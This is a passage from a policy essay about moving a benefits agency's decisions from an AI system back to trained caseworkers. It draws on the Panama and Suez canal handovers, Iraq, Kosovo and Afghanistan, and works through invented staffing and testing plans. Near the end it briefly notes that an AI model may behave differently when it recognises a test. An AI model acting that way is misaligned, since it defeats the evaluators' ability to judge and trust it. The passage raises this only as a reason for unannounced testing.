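Speed is a less convincing measure of success. The average time a ship spent waiting for and passing through the canal fell from 32.9 hours in fiscal 1999 to 26.7 in 2004. But Maritime Professional's *Panama Canal Authority FY 2009 Metrics* (2009) reports that it had been only 22.1 hours in 1992, under the Americans, and that it rose again to 31.55 in 2008 before dropping to 23.06 the next year. Starting from 1999, an unusually slow year, makes the handover look better than it was. The safer conclusion is that long preparation allowed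 the service to continue without obvious harm.

### Suez in 1956

Egypt had no plan of this kind when President Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal. The French-based company that had run the canal then tried to disrupt the service by enticing the pilots away, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. At midnight on a Friday in September, 93 pilots walked out. Time magazine reported that 65 remained, of whom 33 had experience of the canal.

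The first convoy, of 13 ships, set off at half past two that morning with Egyptian pilots. Another 29 ships came through from the other end and arrived on schedule. Over the following week 301 ships passed safely. For a few days the Egyptians ran two convoys a day instead of three, and then returned to the normal timetable.

The staff who remained made this possible only by working extremely hard. John Mecklin, a Time correspondent who travelled through on an Italian supertanker, found that only seven available pilots, three Egyptians and four Greeks who had stayed on, met the old company's standard for big ships. The supertanker's pilot, who had ten years' experience on the canal, was making a third full-length trip in five days and had another ship to pilot at dawn.

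Recruitment for the Suez Canal was quick because it could hire people who already knew most of the job. Between 50 and 60 volunteers from several countries, including a former pilot of Germany's Kiel Canal, were learning on board. Egypt also planned to put 60 more of its own pilots to work after only a month's training. The task didn't need to be redesigned because the route, ships and convoys had not changed, and Suez has no locks.

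Some British and French ships went round Africa instead, which helped to prevent queues, but traffic barely fell. In the seven weeks between nationalisation and the walkout, 2,131 ships had used the canal, or about 300 a week, and the remaining pilots were handling almost exactly the same weekly number. Good weather helped them, with perfect conditions on the first day. Insurers had doubts and raised their rates for the canal by 150 percent.

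Nobody can tell how long the pilots could have kept this up, because the emergency arrangement lasted only about six and a half weeks. On 31 October, after fighting broke out with Israel, Britain and France, Egypt blocked the canal by sinking 47 vessels, and it stayed shut until the following April (Wilson, 2026, *On this day*). The episode shows that an abrupt handover can work, but not that a service can run for years on exhausted staff and month-long training.

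### Counting the scarcest people

Egypt was better placed to run its canal without foreign pilots on the night they walked out than Panama was in 1986, seven years into an orderly transition. At Suez, 65 of 158 pilots (41 percent) remained after the walkout, although there had been no transition. If every foreign pilot had left Panama in 1986, 31 of 230 (13 percent) would have remained.

The Panama Canal handover suggests that the number of people who can do the scarcest job matters more than the length of the transition or the average share of local staff. The average share was reassuring throughout because Panama had plenty of trained people for most jobs. Pilots were scarce, however, and the long transition helped only once the canal's management used it to train them.

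Two successful canal handovers are too few to establish a general rule, and neither canal had to replace its whole workforce. The Congo was in a far worse position at independence because it had hardly any trained senior officials of its own. A canal's bottleneck is also unusually easy to see. In a benefits agency, the scarcest staff might be fraud investigators, or the one team that understands how disability payments interact with pensions, and a manager looking at total staff numbers could easily overlook them.

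### Keeping the old staff under new authority

A government can take charge at once and still keep the people who know the work. Panama and Egypt did this on a small scale. In October 2000, 25 of Panama's 289 canal pilots were foreign, and Egypt kept the four Greek pilots. Some newly independent states, such as Malaysia and Pakistan, did it much more, keeping large numbers of British civil servants.

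The University of Zurich's *Gradualism in the transfer of administration (INDTRANS)* credits Botswana's gradual handover to local officials with creating considerable state capacity. The handover may well have helped, but Botswana was also peaceful and found diamonds soon after independence, so its success is weak evidence for keeping foreign staff.

Keeping foreign officials in their posts suits a country with more authority than expertise. It avoids a gap in the service and retains people who can teach. Its main drawback is that foreigners may occupy the posts in which local officials would gain experience, so the government may still have no one else with their skills ten years later.

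With AI, the equivalent is to give officials the power to decide and keep the system as an adviser or a reserve. An adviser might summarise a claim or point out a missing document, while a reserve would operate only if the backlog passed a set limit. Either arrangement would let an agency transfer authority long before its staff could handle all the work alone.

The danger that people never learn is probably greater with AI than it was with British officials. A government has to think about replacing a foreign official, who draws a salary and eventually retires, but an AI adviser costs little to keep and never retires. An official who sees the AI's recommendation before reading the file can approve recommendations all day without getting better at the job. A reserve can cause the same problem more slowly if managers turn to it whenever work is busy and staff never learn to deal with a queue.

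One remedy is to train caseworkers the way ship pilots are trained, with the trainee handling the ship while the senior pilot watches. Caseworkers could decide a claim and write down their reasons before seeing the AI's answer. The experiment with fraction problems described earlier gives this some support, since people who asked the AI for hints later did better alone than those who asked for answers. But if the agency is removing the AI because it wrongly refuses people, new caseworkers would learn the same mistakes from its answers, so experienced officials would have to check the feedback. The agency should also set an end date for the AI's advice, which would otherwise continue.

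### How many caseworkers, and how soon

The invented benefits agency, whose AI settles 10,000 claims a day, can work out its own version of the pilot count. Suppose a caseworker spends half an hour on each claim and has six productive hours a day. The number needed at work every day is:

10,000 × 0.5 ÷ 6 ≈ 833

The 12 claims a day in the agency's contingency plan work out to half an hour each, but officers reached that pace only when the AI summarised the files. Without summaries they settled eight a day, or one every 45 minutes. At that pace the agency would need 1,250 caseworkers.

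Turning these numbers into a date takes more assumptions, all of them invented:

- Caseworkers are away one working day in eight, so the agency must employ 952 people to have 833 at work.
- Of the 50 appeals officers who can still decide a claim from the documents, 25 teach and the other 25 keep appeals going.
- Each teacher takes eight trainees on a six-month course. A fifth drop out, so 160 of every 200 qualify.
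- The agency loses 5 percent of its qualified caseworkers every six months.

If S is the number of qualified caseworkers after n courses, then:

Sₙ₊₁ = 0.95Sₙ + 160

Starting from zero, the agency has 160 caseworkers after the first course, 312 after the second and 965 after the seventh, three and a half years in. That would be enough if all of them were experienced. But if each of the newest 160 does half the work of an experienced colleague for the first six months, the agency has the equivalent of 885 experienced caseworkers, which is too few. After the eighth course it has the equivalent of 997, so the earliest safe date is four years away, not counting time for tests.

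Hiring faster would not help much, because the agency is short of teachers. Training all 1,200 or so recruits in a single course would take about 150 teachers, and the agency has 25. If it could persuade another 25 former caseworkers to return to teach, it could be ready in two years instead of four. The people who left after the AI arrived are therefore worth tracking down, even if they would come back for only a few days a week.

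The agency can also reduce the work. In the table, a full check takes 45 minutes and a short one 15.

| Checks | Average time per claim | Caseworkers at work | Caseworkers employed | Earliest safe date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full check on every claim | 45 minutes | 1,250 | 1,429 | 6½ years |
| Full check on half, short check on the rest | 30 minutes | 833 | 952 | 4 years |
| Full check on one in six, short check on the rest | 20 minutes | 556 | 635 | 2½ years |

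Short checks let through more mistakes and fraud, and the agency would have to decide how much of either it could accept. Simpler rules can save time without increasing either. A family benefit that depends only on a child's age and address is quicker to check and easier to teach than one that also depends on the parents' income. If simpler rules brought the average down to 20 minutes and cut both the course and the slow period after it to three months, the agency could be ready in 15 months. Simplifying the rules would need new legislation, though, and some families would gain or lose money.

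Staff turnover can ruin the plan. If the agency kept the full check on every claim and lost 10 percent of its caseworkers every six months instead of 5, it would take 14 years to be ready, because towards the end almost as many people would leave as qualify. At that point, better pay or a more bearable job would help far more than another recruitment campaign. Panamanian staff at the Panama Canal earned American wages, many times the average local income, which must have made it easier to keep them.

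Counter staff may also be scarcer than caseworkers. They can check only 1,000 identities a day, enough to keep about 83 caseworkers busy at 12 claims each. If the agency trained 952 caseworkers without adding counter staff, it would repeat Panama's early mistake, with a nearly full workforce waiting for a few people to do one job.

### Paying for people before they are needed

In the four-year plan, the agency pays for about 2,000 person-years of qualified caseworkers before the transfer, in addition to the trainees and the AI. At £40,000 per person-year, that comes to roughly £80 million. Giving caseworkers real claims as soon as they qualify, rather than waiting until the transfer, keeps them in practice and reveals problems early. The agency still pays for more capacity than it uses, because the AI has to remain available.

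The Panama Canal Commission had to cover its costs from tolls and other charges, so shipowners in effect paid to train the canal's next operators. A benefits agency can't charge people who have just lost their jobs, so the money would have to come from taxpayers or the AI supplier. A government could require suppliers to pay into a retraining fund from the day the contract starts. Suppliers would probably add the cost to their prices, but the agency would at least see the full price of depending on AI before it signed.

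An agency that pays for spare staff out of its ordinary budget will be tempted to cut them. Even the canal commission, with the handover approaching, set out to become "lean and mean", as one of its lawyers put it. *Panama Canal employees jump ship* (Saldarini, 1999) reports that nearly 1,000 employees accepted payments to leave. The pilots' association warned that about 55 of 280 pilots would also leave, taking 44 percent of the group's collective experience with them, because the commission planned longer hours and fewer trips with two pilots aboard. *Pilots warn of growing threat to safety* (Stares, 2000) puts the expected saving at around $10 million a year. The association was in a dispute over pay and conditions at the time, and the accident figures do not support its fears about safety. The canal had 289 pilots in October 2000, so it had at least replaced those who left.

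Eriksen (2000), in *The Panama Canal in Transition*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture, reports that shipping companies also worried that the new operator might cut training after two or three years to make a profit. Accidents were at their lowest in decades in 2004, which suggests that any cuts had done no serious harm by then. A benefits agency would face the same temptation with less to restrain it, because a badly trained official's wrong refusals are harder to detect than a ship running aground and may never come to light. The ministry should therefore fund training separately, through the transfer and for several years after it, so that managers cannot spend the money on anything else.

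## Deciding what moves first and what stays

Once an agency has trained its first caseworkers, it has to decide which work they take over first and how much of the old system to remove. The occupying powers in Iraq got much of this wrong in 2003. A few weeks after an American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein that April, they ordered the dismissal of the entire army and a large part of the senior civil service. They and later Iraqi governments then spent years trying to bring some of those people back.

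### What the two orders removed

On 16 May the Coalition Provisional Authority (2003), the occupation government led by the American diplomat Paul Bremer, issued Order 1 against Saddam's Baath Party. The order dismissed everyone in four senior party ranks from their public jobs and barred them from holding another. It also dismissed every full party member, whatever their rank, from the top three layers of management at ministries, state companies, universities and hospitals.

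A week later Order 2 dissolved the armed forces, the defence and information ministries, the intelligence services, several militias and the National Olympic Committee. In a Coalition Provisional Authority memo of 19 May, Bremer put the defence ministry's staff alone at about 400,000. Most would get a single payment worth a month's wages, which would come late because the authority had no staff lists. Colonels and above would get nothing unless they could prove they had not been senior party members.

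Estimates of how many civilians lost their jobs range from 10,000 to 140,000. The lowest comes from *Occupying Iraq* (Dobbins and colleagues, 2009), a history by the American research organisation RAND. That figure covers only the first three months, according to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq Debaathification* puts job losses at about 30,000 in civilian ministries and 500,000 in the military and intelligence services.

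In *A Bitter Legacy*, Sissons and Al-Saiedi (2013) used records from the Iraqi commission that later ran the purge. These list 41,324 civilian dismissals by about mid-2004. The commission said this was 69 percent of the senior party members in civilian posts, but it also counted 45,111 such members, which would make it 92 percent. In 2007 a commission official gave a figure of 140,000, mostly people too junior for the four ranks, but Sissons and Al-Saiedi found nothing to support it. The evidence supports little more precision than "tens of thousands."

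### Inside the ministries

Some ministries lost far more staff than others. The education ministry had dismissed 16,149 people by June 2004, nearly all its senior party members. The total was so high because many teachers held the lowest of the four ranks. Schools struggled to function, and in April 2004 Bremer ordered the return of several thousand staff, though it is unclear how many came back. The science ministry dismissed only 120 and kept 2,351. It had taken in the staff of the old atomic energy ministry, and Sissons and Al-Saiedi doubt that anyone wanted nuclear scientists out of work.

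The most detailed example is the Ministry of Finance, which had about 6,600 staff in 2004. The commission listed 1,192 people there as subject to the purge, while the ministry's committee counted 479 dismissals. The larger figure may include security staff posted to the ministry. One typist went to collect her July 2003 pay and found it marked "last salary". The head of Rasheed Bank, which belonged to the ministry, heard the news from an American adviser and left the same day.

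The effect on the ministry's work is disputed. American officials had at first quietly kept some key people despite their party rank. The Iraqi officials interviewed noticed no great change, but the ministry had been able to do very little even before the purge. Foreign advisers saw damage, especially when several senior officials left together in 2005. One adviser complained in 2006 that the ministry had no real management and that recent appointees had not brought its problems under control. Sissons and Al-Saiedi could find only 15 former employees to interview, and the case provides weaker evidence about the effect on the ministry than about how people left.

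### Category, replacement and exceptions

The purge combined three errors, and an agency could make any one of them without the others.

Order 1 of Bremer's Coalition Provisional Authority removed people by party rank, whether they taught arithmetic or ran a prison, without checking what each post did. Officials did consider function for some ministries. A draft of 10 May had listed the Ministry of Military Industrialization for dissolution, but nine days later Bremer spared it because its companies did important civilian work. He also kept the Interior Ministry, which oversaw the police, customs and, "incredibly, the sewer system".

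An agency would make the same mistake if it banned everything with "AI" in its name. It might lose a harmless program that finds 200 claims that list the same bank account, and keep an old spreadsheet that wrongly refuses people.

The authority also removed people before it had replacements. Order 2 promised a "New Iraqi Corps" but gave no size or date. *De-Ba`thification in Iraq* (Dougherty, 2014) cites a news report from that June describing a plan for 40,000 soldiers in three years, about a tenth of the number dismissed. After weeks of protests, including one in which two Iraqis died, the authority agreed to pay 250,000 former soldiers, though it could not use them as an army.

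Finally, the route for exceptions did not work. Dismissed officials could appeal or ask for an exception, but almost none of the finance employees had heard of appeals. To request an exception, they needed statements from their head of department and five colleagues, and the names of five members of their old party cell. Of the 14 who applied, six had returned by February 2006. Most of the six had waited 7 to 15 months, although answers were due within 12 weeks, and some of the other applicants had waited much longer without a reply.

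The national figures are again inconsistent. A source on the commission told the US Embassy Baghdad (2005) that it had granted 17,500 exceptions that year, but its reinstatement orders from 2004 to early 2006 cover only 9,088 people.

### Why correction took years

The Americans soon lost control of the purge. In autumn 2003 they passed it to a commission led by Ahmad Chalabi, a politician who had lobbied for it from exile. According to an internal American memo, *Debaathification Regulations* (2004), the authority had "few good options" by then. The commission cancelled earlier reinstatements and extended the ban to senior positions in politics and the media.

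The commission was hard to challenge because it held the files and few politicians understood the procedures. At a workshop for senior Iraqi officials in 2007, only the commission's own representatives had ever consulted the legal documents, which ran to hundreds of pages.

Bremer withdrew the commission's powers when he left Iraq in June 2004, but the interim constitution protected it. The next government cut off its funding but could not close it. A 2008 reform law replaced it with a new body that kept most of its staff and also had no end date. In 2010 that body tried to bar 511 candidates from a parliamentary election in which Chalabi was standing.

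*Lessons of the Iraqi De-Ba'athification Program for Iraq's Future* (Terrill, 2012) warns that commissions like the one that ran de-Ba'athification can become part of a country's power structure and then be extremely difficult to abolish. The Iraq Inquiry thought a more independent body would have been better, though hard to create. A benefits agency could have a milder form of this problem if its unwinding office alone decided which software to keep and the office's jobs depended on finding more to remove.

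### The case for removing so much

Bremer argued in the memo that dissolving the security services was critical to convincing Iraqis that Saddam was not coming back. Order 1 had been popular, so he expected the public to support Order 2 too. He also knew that cutting off military pensioners could lead to serious discontent and terrorism, so he recommended continuing most existing pensions. According to Terrill, supporters of a deep purge pointed out that Baathists had previously risen to power by infiltrating government institutions, and they feared "Saddamism without Saddam" if many stayed.

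Defenders also say that the army had already dissolved itself. The Iraq Inquiry records that some Iraqi leaders had asked Bremer to extend the purge to the army. In the civil service, the stated aim was to remove a small group at the top. Sissons and Al-Saiedi agree that Chalabi's commission was largely responsible for the mass dismissals. RAND's historians add that the 10,000 people who left in the first three months were fewer than the number of senior officials who normally leave when the American presidency changes hands.

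These are good arguments for removing Saddam's loyalists from power, but weak ones for identifying them by rank. Egypt Independent reports that American and British officials had agreed to remove only the top three ranks, at most 5,000 people, and that including the fourth added about 30,000. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that stopping at three could have been far less damaging. The comparison with Washington also fails, because a new American president arrives with people to appoint and most of the civil service stays.

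Public support also had limits, as most respondents to a mid-2003 survey thought it unfair to punish people merely for belonging to the party. Even if the soldiers had already gone home, the authority could have recalled some units and screened their officers instead of abolishing everything.

Iraq had also just been through an invasion and widespread looting, so nobody can say how much of the later violence the two orders caused. The case for a deep purge would be strongest if an attacker controlled the AI. Even then, the agency would need to know which services depend on each part before removing it.

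### Standards before status in Kosovo

In Kosovo, the United Nations took almost the opposite approach. It had governed the territory since 1999, when a NATO bombing campaign forced Serbian troops to leave. Nobody had settled whether Kosovo would become independent or stay part of Serbia. In April 2002 the head of the UN mission, Michael Steiner, told the Security Council that Kosovo would have to make progress on a set of standards before discussing its status. The standards covered eight areas, including democratic institutions, the rule of law, freedom of movement, the return of refugees, the economy and dialogue with the Serbian government.

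The policy gave Kosovo's leaders, most of them Albanian, a reason to protect the Serb minority. It was also meant to prevent a handover to institutions that could not cope. But some of the standards were largely beyond the leaders' control. They had to improve freedom of movement and the rule of law while the UN controlled the police and the courts. Dialogue with Serbia required Serbia to take part. Investors stayed away partly because Kosovo's status was uncertain, so the wait held back the economy. For the first year and a half, there was no date for reviewing progress. In November 2003 the United States and its partners offered to review progress in mid-2005.

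In March 2004 riots broke out across Kosovo after reports, which investigators never confirmed, that Serbs had chased Albanian children into a river where they drowned. Nineteen people died and about 4,000, mostly Serbs, fled their homes. The UN Secretary-General asked the Norwegian diplomat Kai Eide to assess the situation, and Eide reported that summer that "standards before status" had lost credibility. He recommended concentrating on the most urgent standards, giving local leaders more power and preparing for talks on status. In 2005 he found progress still uneven but advised starting the talks because he thought further delay was unlikely to help. Kosovo declared independence in 2008, but Serbia still rejects it.

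One objection is that the UN rewarded violence by dropping its conditions after the riots. The UN would have done better to fix the policy earlier, when the change could not have looked like a concession. Unemployment and hostility left over from the war also helped cause the riots, so they do not prove that conditions always fail.

### Conditions or dates

Panama's canal treaty set a fixed date for the handover. Everyone could plan around it, and neither side could delay it by arguing about whether Panama was ready. But the canal was due to change hands on that date even if Panama still had too few trained pilots.

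A condition protects the service from an unprepared operator, but it can delay the handover indefinitely, especially if whoever judges whether it has been met benefits from waiting. An agency would repeat Kosovo's mistake if it required officials to match the AI on 10,000 claims a day before they could decide any, because they cannot reach that standard without deciding real claims. A fairer condition would cover only the next step and depend on things the staff control, such as deciding practice claims accurately.

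The agency can combine the two by setting a date for each review and conditions for each transfer. At each review, an outside auditor independent of both the supplier and the unwinding office would check the conditions. If the staff had not met them, the minister would have to pay for what was missing, reduce the transfer or return some work to the AI, then set the next review date. This would prevent a handover to untrained staff without letting anyone postpone the decision for years.

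### Four rules for the order of steps

The two cases and Panama suggest four rules. Because the rules come partly from these cases, the fact that they fit the cases is only modest evidence for them.

A function should move only after the functions it relies on. In Iraq, Bremer's authority dismissed the soldiers before it had the staff lists it needed to pay them, and before anyone else could take over their work. In Kosovo, local leaders had to help Serbs return home but did not control the police those families would rely on.

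A handover should begin with functions where errors are visible and easy to undo. In Iraq, the shortage of teachers became obvious within months, and Bremer could order some of them back. The army was much harder to restore once its units had scattered. By the commission's own estimate, only about 80,000 military and security staff had returned to government service by 2007. The UN partly followed this rule in Kosovo by handing over schools and hospitals before the police. That did not prevent the riots, which suggests that a handover also needs a credible final step, however safe the first one is.

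The power to check and overrule decisions should move early, but not to the people running the removal. Kosovo supports moving it early, since the UN kept the final say there for years and Eide wanted local leaders to have more authority. In Iraq, Chalabi's commission ran the purge and within months also gained power over exceptions, which it used to make the purge harder to correct.

A handover should not begin with a function that is already failing. Panama's railway, already in decline when Panama received it, is one warning. Iraq's finance ministry was so weak in 2003 that observers still disagree about whether the dismissals hurt it, which suggests that an agency starting with a failing service will also learn little about its new staff. The exception is a service that is failing because of the AI, where waiting would prolong the harm. Kosovo is little help in deciding what to move first,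 since the UN had to rebuild most institutions there at once.

### A plan for the benefits agency

The hypothetical benefits agency can keep its online form and ordinary payment program because both follow instructions that officials can read and change. But officials have to take over the power to decide who gets money, who must wait and who is suspected of fraud.

The agency could start in one region that receives a tenth of the claims, or 1,000 a day. Its counter staff can already check that many identities if it concentrates them there. If caseworkers work at the pace assumed in the agency's four-year training plan, the region needs 95 of them on the payroll. The first course produces more than that, but new caseworkers are slow, so they can begin with one benefit and take on the rest after a year. Family benefit is the best one to start with because officials can easily check a child's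 age and address. Disability claims should come later if the agency already has a long queue of them.

All the numbers in the plan are invented, and the dates run from the start of the first course.

| Stage and review date | What moves | Entry condition | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At once | Appeals officers can overrule any AI decision, and a named official can pause the system | The law gives them this power, and the AI keeps the documents and reasons for each new refusal | Require a second officer to approve each reversal until the problem is fixed |
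| 2. Three months | Intake and identity checks in one region | Officials find urgent claims on the day they arrive, and the AI can still read the files they sort | Send the region's new forms to the AI again |
| 3. Six months | Family benefit decisions in that region, with approval of the payments | 160 caseworkers have qualified, and experienced officers agree with 97 in 100 of their practice decisions | Give new claims to the AI while officials finish those they have opened |
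| 4. One year | Unemployment decisions in the region, then disability | The caseworkers have six months' experience, and the disability queue has stopped growing | Return one benefit at a time, without stopping anyone's existing payments |
| 5. From 18 months to four years | The other regions, one at a time | The next region has enough caseworkers and counter staff for its usual claims and a tenth more | Return the newest region's claims to the AI and delay the next region |
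| 6. Four years | Fraud detection everywhere | Investigators using simple rules catch as many known frauds as the AI does | Switch the AI's warnings back on, but let officials decide whether to hold a payment |

Payments do not need a separate stage. The ordinary program keeps sending the money, and officials approve new payments as they take over the decisions. Each stage can be reversed only while the AI is available and someone keeps it up to date with the benefit rules.

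### When two rules conflict

Fraud detection comes last in this plan for two reasons. Mistakes in it are among the hardest to see, because a successful fraud looks like an ordinary claim. The agency has also deleted its old fraud rules and would have to start from nothing. If the agency followed only the rule about dependence, it would move fraud detection before decisions and payments, since both rely on it.

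The choice depends on whether the AI can safely keep checking for fraud in the meantime. Caseworkers need a working fraud check, and for now it does not matter whether people or software run it. If the AI is reliable and the supplier is cooperating, the agency can move decisions to officials first and let them judge each of the AI's warnings. If an attacker may have tampered with the AI, or the supplier is about to withdraw it, the agency has to build its own fraud check before it hands over many decisions. The new check would miss more fraud at first, but waiting for a perfect one would leave new claimants without money.

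While the AI keeps the job, the agency can make the AI's errors easier to see. Suppose 2 percent of claims are fraudulent. If investigators thoroughly examined 1,000 randomly chosen claims a month, they would expect to find about 20 frauds and could count how many the AI had missed. At two hours per claim and 20 working days a month, this would take about 17 investigators, who could later form the core of the agency's own fraud team.

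## Testing the new operators without the AI behind them

Caseworkers in the benefits agency's first region could meet every condition for taking on more claims and still depend on the AI to summarise their files, or to clear the queue if they fell behind. A service that runs well with this support can fail once it is removed. The best-studied example is Afghanistan, where NATO handed responsibility for security to Afghan forces between 2011 and 2014 and then withdrew most of its troops.

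### Two steps in Afghanistan

The NATO-led force had up to 140,000 troops on about 825 bases. It first transferred responsibility for security to the Afghan army and police in five groups of districts, called tranches, while its troops stayed to advise and support them. Later it closed the bases or gave them to Afghan forces. *Security Transitions* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2021) measured the effects of the two steps separately.

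The study used military records of more than 200,000 insurgent attacks from 2008 to 2014, and a NATO survey of about 370,000 Afghans from 2008 to 2016. To find out when bases closed, the researchers searched news reports and soldiers' photos and videos, and traced 170 of 338 main bases.

For the first step, they compared the change in violence in districts that had just been transferred with the change in districts still under NATO. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. For district d in military region r and quarter t, the equation is:

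y(d,t) = α(d) + β(r,t) + γH(d,t) + η(d)t + ε(d,t)

Here y is the logarithm of one plus the number of attacks. α allows for lasting differences between districts, β for anything that affected a whole region in that quarter, and η for each district's own trend. H changes from 0 to 1 when Afghan forces take over, so γ is the effect of the transfer. ε is everything else.

The order of the transfers was not random, because officials assessed whether each district was ready and President Hamid Karzai also wanted an ethnic and regional balance. But violence was not already falling in the chosen districts before their transfer, which supports the comparison. After the transfer, attacks with casualties and roadside bombings both fell slightly, by about 0.12 and 0.075 standard deviations respectively.

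The second step was harder to measure. In a simple comparison, closing bases seemed to make no difference to violence, but commanders may have closed bases first where they expected calm, which would hide any harm. Fetzer and colleagues needed an instrumental variable, something that affected when bases closed but had no other connection with violence. They used the travel distance to the nearest of ten airports that could take large cargo planes. Equipment had to go through these airports, so remote bases tended to close first. One base on the Pakistani border sent most of its equipment 73 kilometres inland and then another 185 to Bagram to be flown out.

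They used distance to predict when each district's last base would close, then compared violence with the predicted closures. This works only if distance had no other effect on changes in violence after 2011. Nobody can prove that, though the results held when they allowed for distance to ordinary airports and to provincial borders.

On this measure, closures raised violence by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, which more than cancelled the earlier fall. The estimates are imprecise. For attacks with casualties, the margin of error covers a range from almost nothing to about 1.1 standard deviations, and the rise in direct gunfire attacks could be due to chance. The survey results, shown here in percentage points, are clearer.

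| Share of Afghans who said that | Change after the transfer | Further change after the bases closed |
|---|---|---|
| Security had improved | +6.2 | −17.7 |
| The Taliban had grown weaker | +6.1 | −20.5 |
| They saw the Afghan army at least monthly | −0.8 (could be chance) | +16.0 |
| Afghan forces brought security | +4.4 | −12.1 |

After NATO left, people saw more of their own army but felt less safe. A benefits agency could be misled in the same way if it counted the files officials opened rather than the claims they decided correctly.

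### Why violence fell first

Fetzer and colleagues argue that Taliban fighters held back after each transfer so that Afghan forces would look capable, then attacked once NATO had left and could not easily return.

A small model shows when this would make sense. The Taliban is either strong or weak, and NATO cannot tell which. Let σ be the chance that it is weak. In simplified notation, a Taliban attack after the withdrawal costs NATO 1, and staying to prevent one costs k. If the Taliban keeps quiet whether it is strong or weak, NATO learns nothing from the calm. Its expected loss from leaving is then 1 − σ, and it leaves if that is less than k. An early attack would reveal that the Taliban is strong, and NATO would stay as long as k is less than 1. A strong Taliban that cares more about the future than the present therefore waits when:

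1 − σ < k < 1

Suppose NATO thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the Taliban is strong, and that staying would be half as bad for it as an attack. Since 0.3 is less than 0.5, a quiet year is enough for NATO to decide to leave.

Fetzer and colleagues considered other explanations. The Taliban may have found it harder to recruit with fewer foreigners to fight, or Afghan forces may have been better at the job. Either could explain the fall in violence but not the later rise. Afghan command and NATO support might also have worked unusually well together until the support ended. If so, the transfer should have changed something about how the two forces worked, such as the conduct of Afghan soldiers or the use of air support, medical evacuation and bomb clearance, but the researchers found no such change.

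This evidence counts against a temporary boost from teamwork, but the support may still have mattered. Losing it could explain why violence rose, even though it stayed the same while violence fell and so cannot explain the fall.

The signalling account has a weakness too. NATO had already set a 2014 deadline, and its leaders called the process irreversible, so the Taliban may not have needed to persuade anyone. Fetzer and colleagues accept that the Taliban may have held back only to speed up NATO's departure. Still, some officials took the calm for progress. In July 2013 the US Defense Department credited Afghan forces with "an increasing level of effectiveness".

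### From the withdrawal to the collapse

A smaller American force remained after 2014 and sometimes rescued Afghan troops. In 2015 the Taliban captured Kunduz, the first provincial capital to fall since the start of the war, and American forces helped to retake it. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by SIGAR, the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction, suggests that such rescues led President Ashraf Ghani to expect more.

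In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw all its troops and contractors. American airstrikes fell from 7,423 in 2019 to 1,631 in 2020, and almost half of the 2020 strikes came before the agreement.

Official descriptions of Afghan forces as independent hid how much help they received. The forces reported carrying out 95 percent of operations on their own, but they relied on the Americans for almost all their supplies and intelligence. Ghani assumed they were handling both themselves, according to an official close to him. The highest rating American assessors gave Afghan units during the handover was "independent with advisors". By July 2020, Afghan commandos were conducting nearly all their missions without American troops beside them, but completing only about half as many as a year earlier.

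The Afghan air force depended heavily on foreign contractors. Afghan mechanics did at most 40 percent of the maintenance on most types of aircraft. They were expected to fully maintain their Russian-made helicopters by 2019, but the United States began replacing these with more complex Black Hawks, which delayed self-sufficiency until at least 2030. The contractors left in May and June 2021. General Sami Sadat, a former Afghan commander, told SIGAR that within months, 60 percent of the Black Hawks could not fly. Many bases could get supplies only by air, and some ran out of ammunition. Contractors had also run the computer system that tracked the army's supplies, so Afghan officials could barely find out what they had.

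A test protects a service only if a bad result can delay the handover. In Afghanistan, the Pentagon had a warning in 2019, when contractors lost access to one air base because they could work only where coalition forces were in control, Defense One (2022) reported. In January 2021 SIGAR told the Pentagon that the Afghan air force could not survive a U.S. withdrawal, according to PBS's *Watchdog warned of Afghan air force collapse ahead of U.S. pullout*, but the withdrawal went ahead.

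The Taliban took 33 of Afghanistan's 34 provinces in the ten days from 6 August 2021. Losing American support was only part of the reason. SIGAR lists six short-term causes and eight deeper ones, including corruption, frequent changes of commander and the lack of a national security plan. Many soldiers had gone months without pay, and the 2020 US-Taliban agreement convinced many that they had already lost. Local leaders and commanders negotiated surrenders, often without a fight.

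Nobody can say how much each cause contributed. The US Defense and State Departments mostly declined to answer SIGAR's questions, so SIGAR relied heavily on former Afghan officials, who had reasons to blame the Americans. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) adds that many of the former American officials it interviewed thought the mission might never have been achievable. The Afghanistan War Commission, which Congress set up to study the whole war, will not publish its findings until August 2027.

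### What carries over to AI

In any handover, as in Afghanistan, a backstop can make its successor look more capable than it is by doing some of the work or by being available when something goes wrong. The signalling account applies to fewer handovers because it requires an opponent who watches and waits, and most public offices face no opponent quite like the Taliban.

Liu and colleagues found that people did worse at fractions and reading comprehension after losing an AI assistant. The puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* varied the price of help at random. People who had been offered cheap help later took 112 seconds per puzzle on their own, compared with 92 for those who never had any. Both groups were equally accurate, so a test that counted only mistakes would not have shown the difference.

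People who have used AI help do not always perform worse when it is removed. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which people who had used an AI assistant did no worse on follow-up questions without it. Those with less education did slightly better. The questions came straight after the task, so they do not measure lasting skill.

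Some of those involved in an unwinding might behave differently when they are being watched. Fraudsters may wait until the AI has stopped checking claims. A supplier that wants to keep its contract may provide unusually good support during a trial, and an AI model that recognises a test may behave differently than it normally would. It helps to run unannounced tests and to continue checks after the AI has gone.

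### Four tests, each with less help

A trial justifies the delay it causes only if it can expose a failure, so each test should remove some help that the previous one allowed. The following procedure is a proposal based on the evidence above, and its numbers are invented.

The first test is a parallel run, in which officials and the AI process the same cases separately and the agency compares the results. An official decides a claim and records the reasons and the time taken before anyone can see the AI's answer. The official must also work without the AI's summary and its ranking of urgent claims, so that the two decisions are separate. A parallel run is safe because the agency can check both answers before sending one out. It is also the easiest test to pass, since no claimant depends on the official's answer alone.

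Next, the agency switches the AI off in one region for a day, and later for a week. Staff should have advance notice of the first few shutdowns but not the later ones. The agency should decide beforehand when managers may switch the AI back on, and count the test as failed whenever they do. It should keep measuring for a week or two afterwards, because an office can get through a single day by leaving the difficult files until the AI returns. The agency should repeat short tests every year, since it can't rely on a fallback that nobody practises.

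The third test adds heavy demand and unusual cases. Suppose the region usually receives 1,000 claims a day and its officials can decide 1,100. A factory closure then raises demand to 1,300 a day for 20 working days. The queue grows by 200 claims a day, so a one-day test would end with only 200 waiting, but after 20 days there are 4,000. When demand returns to normal, officials can clear only 100 extra claims a day, so the queue lasts another 40 working days.

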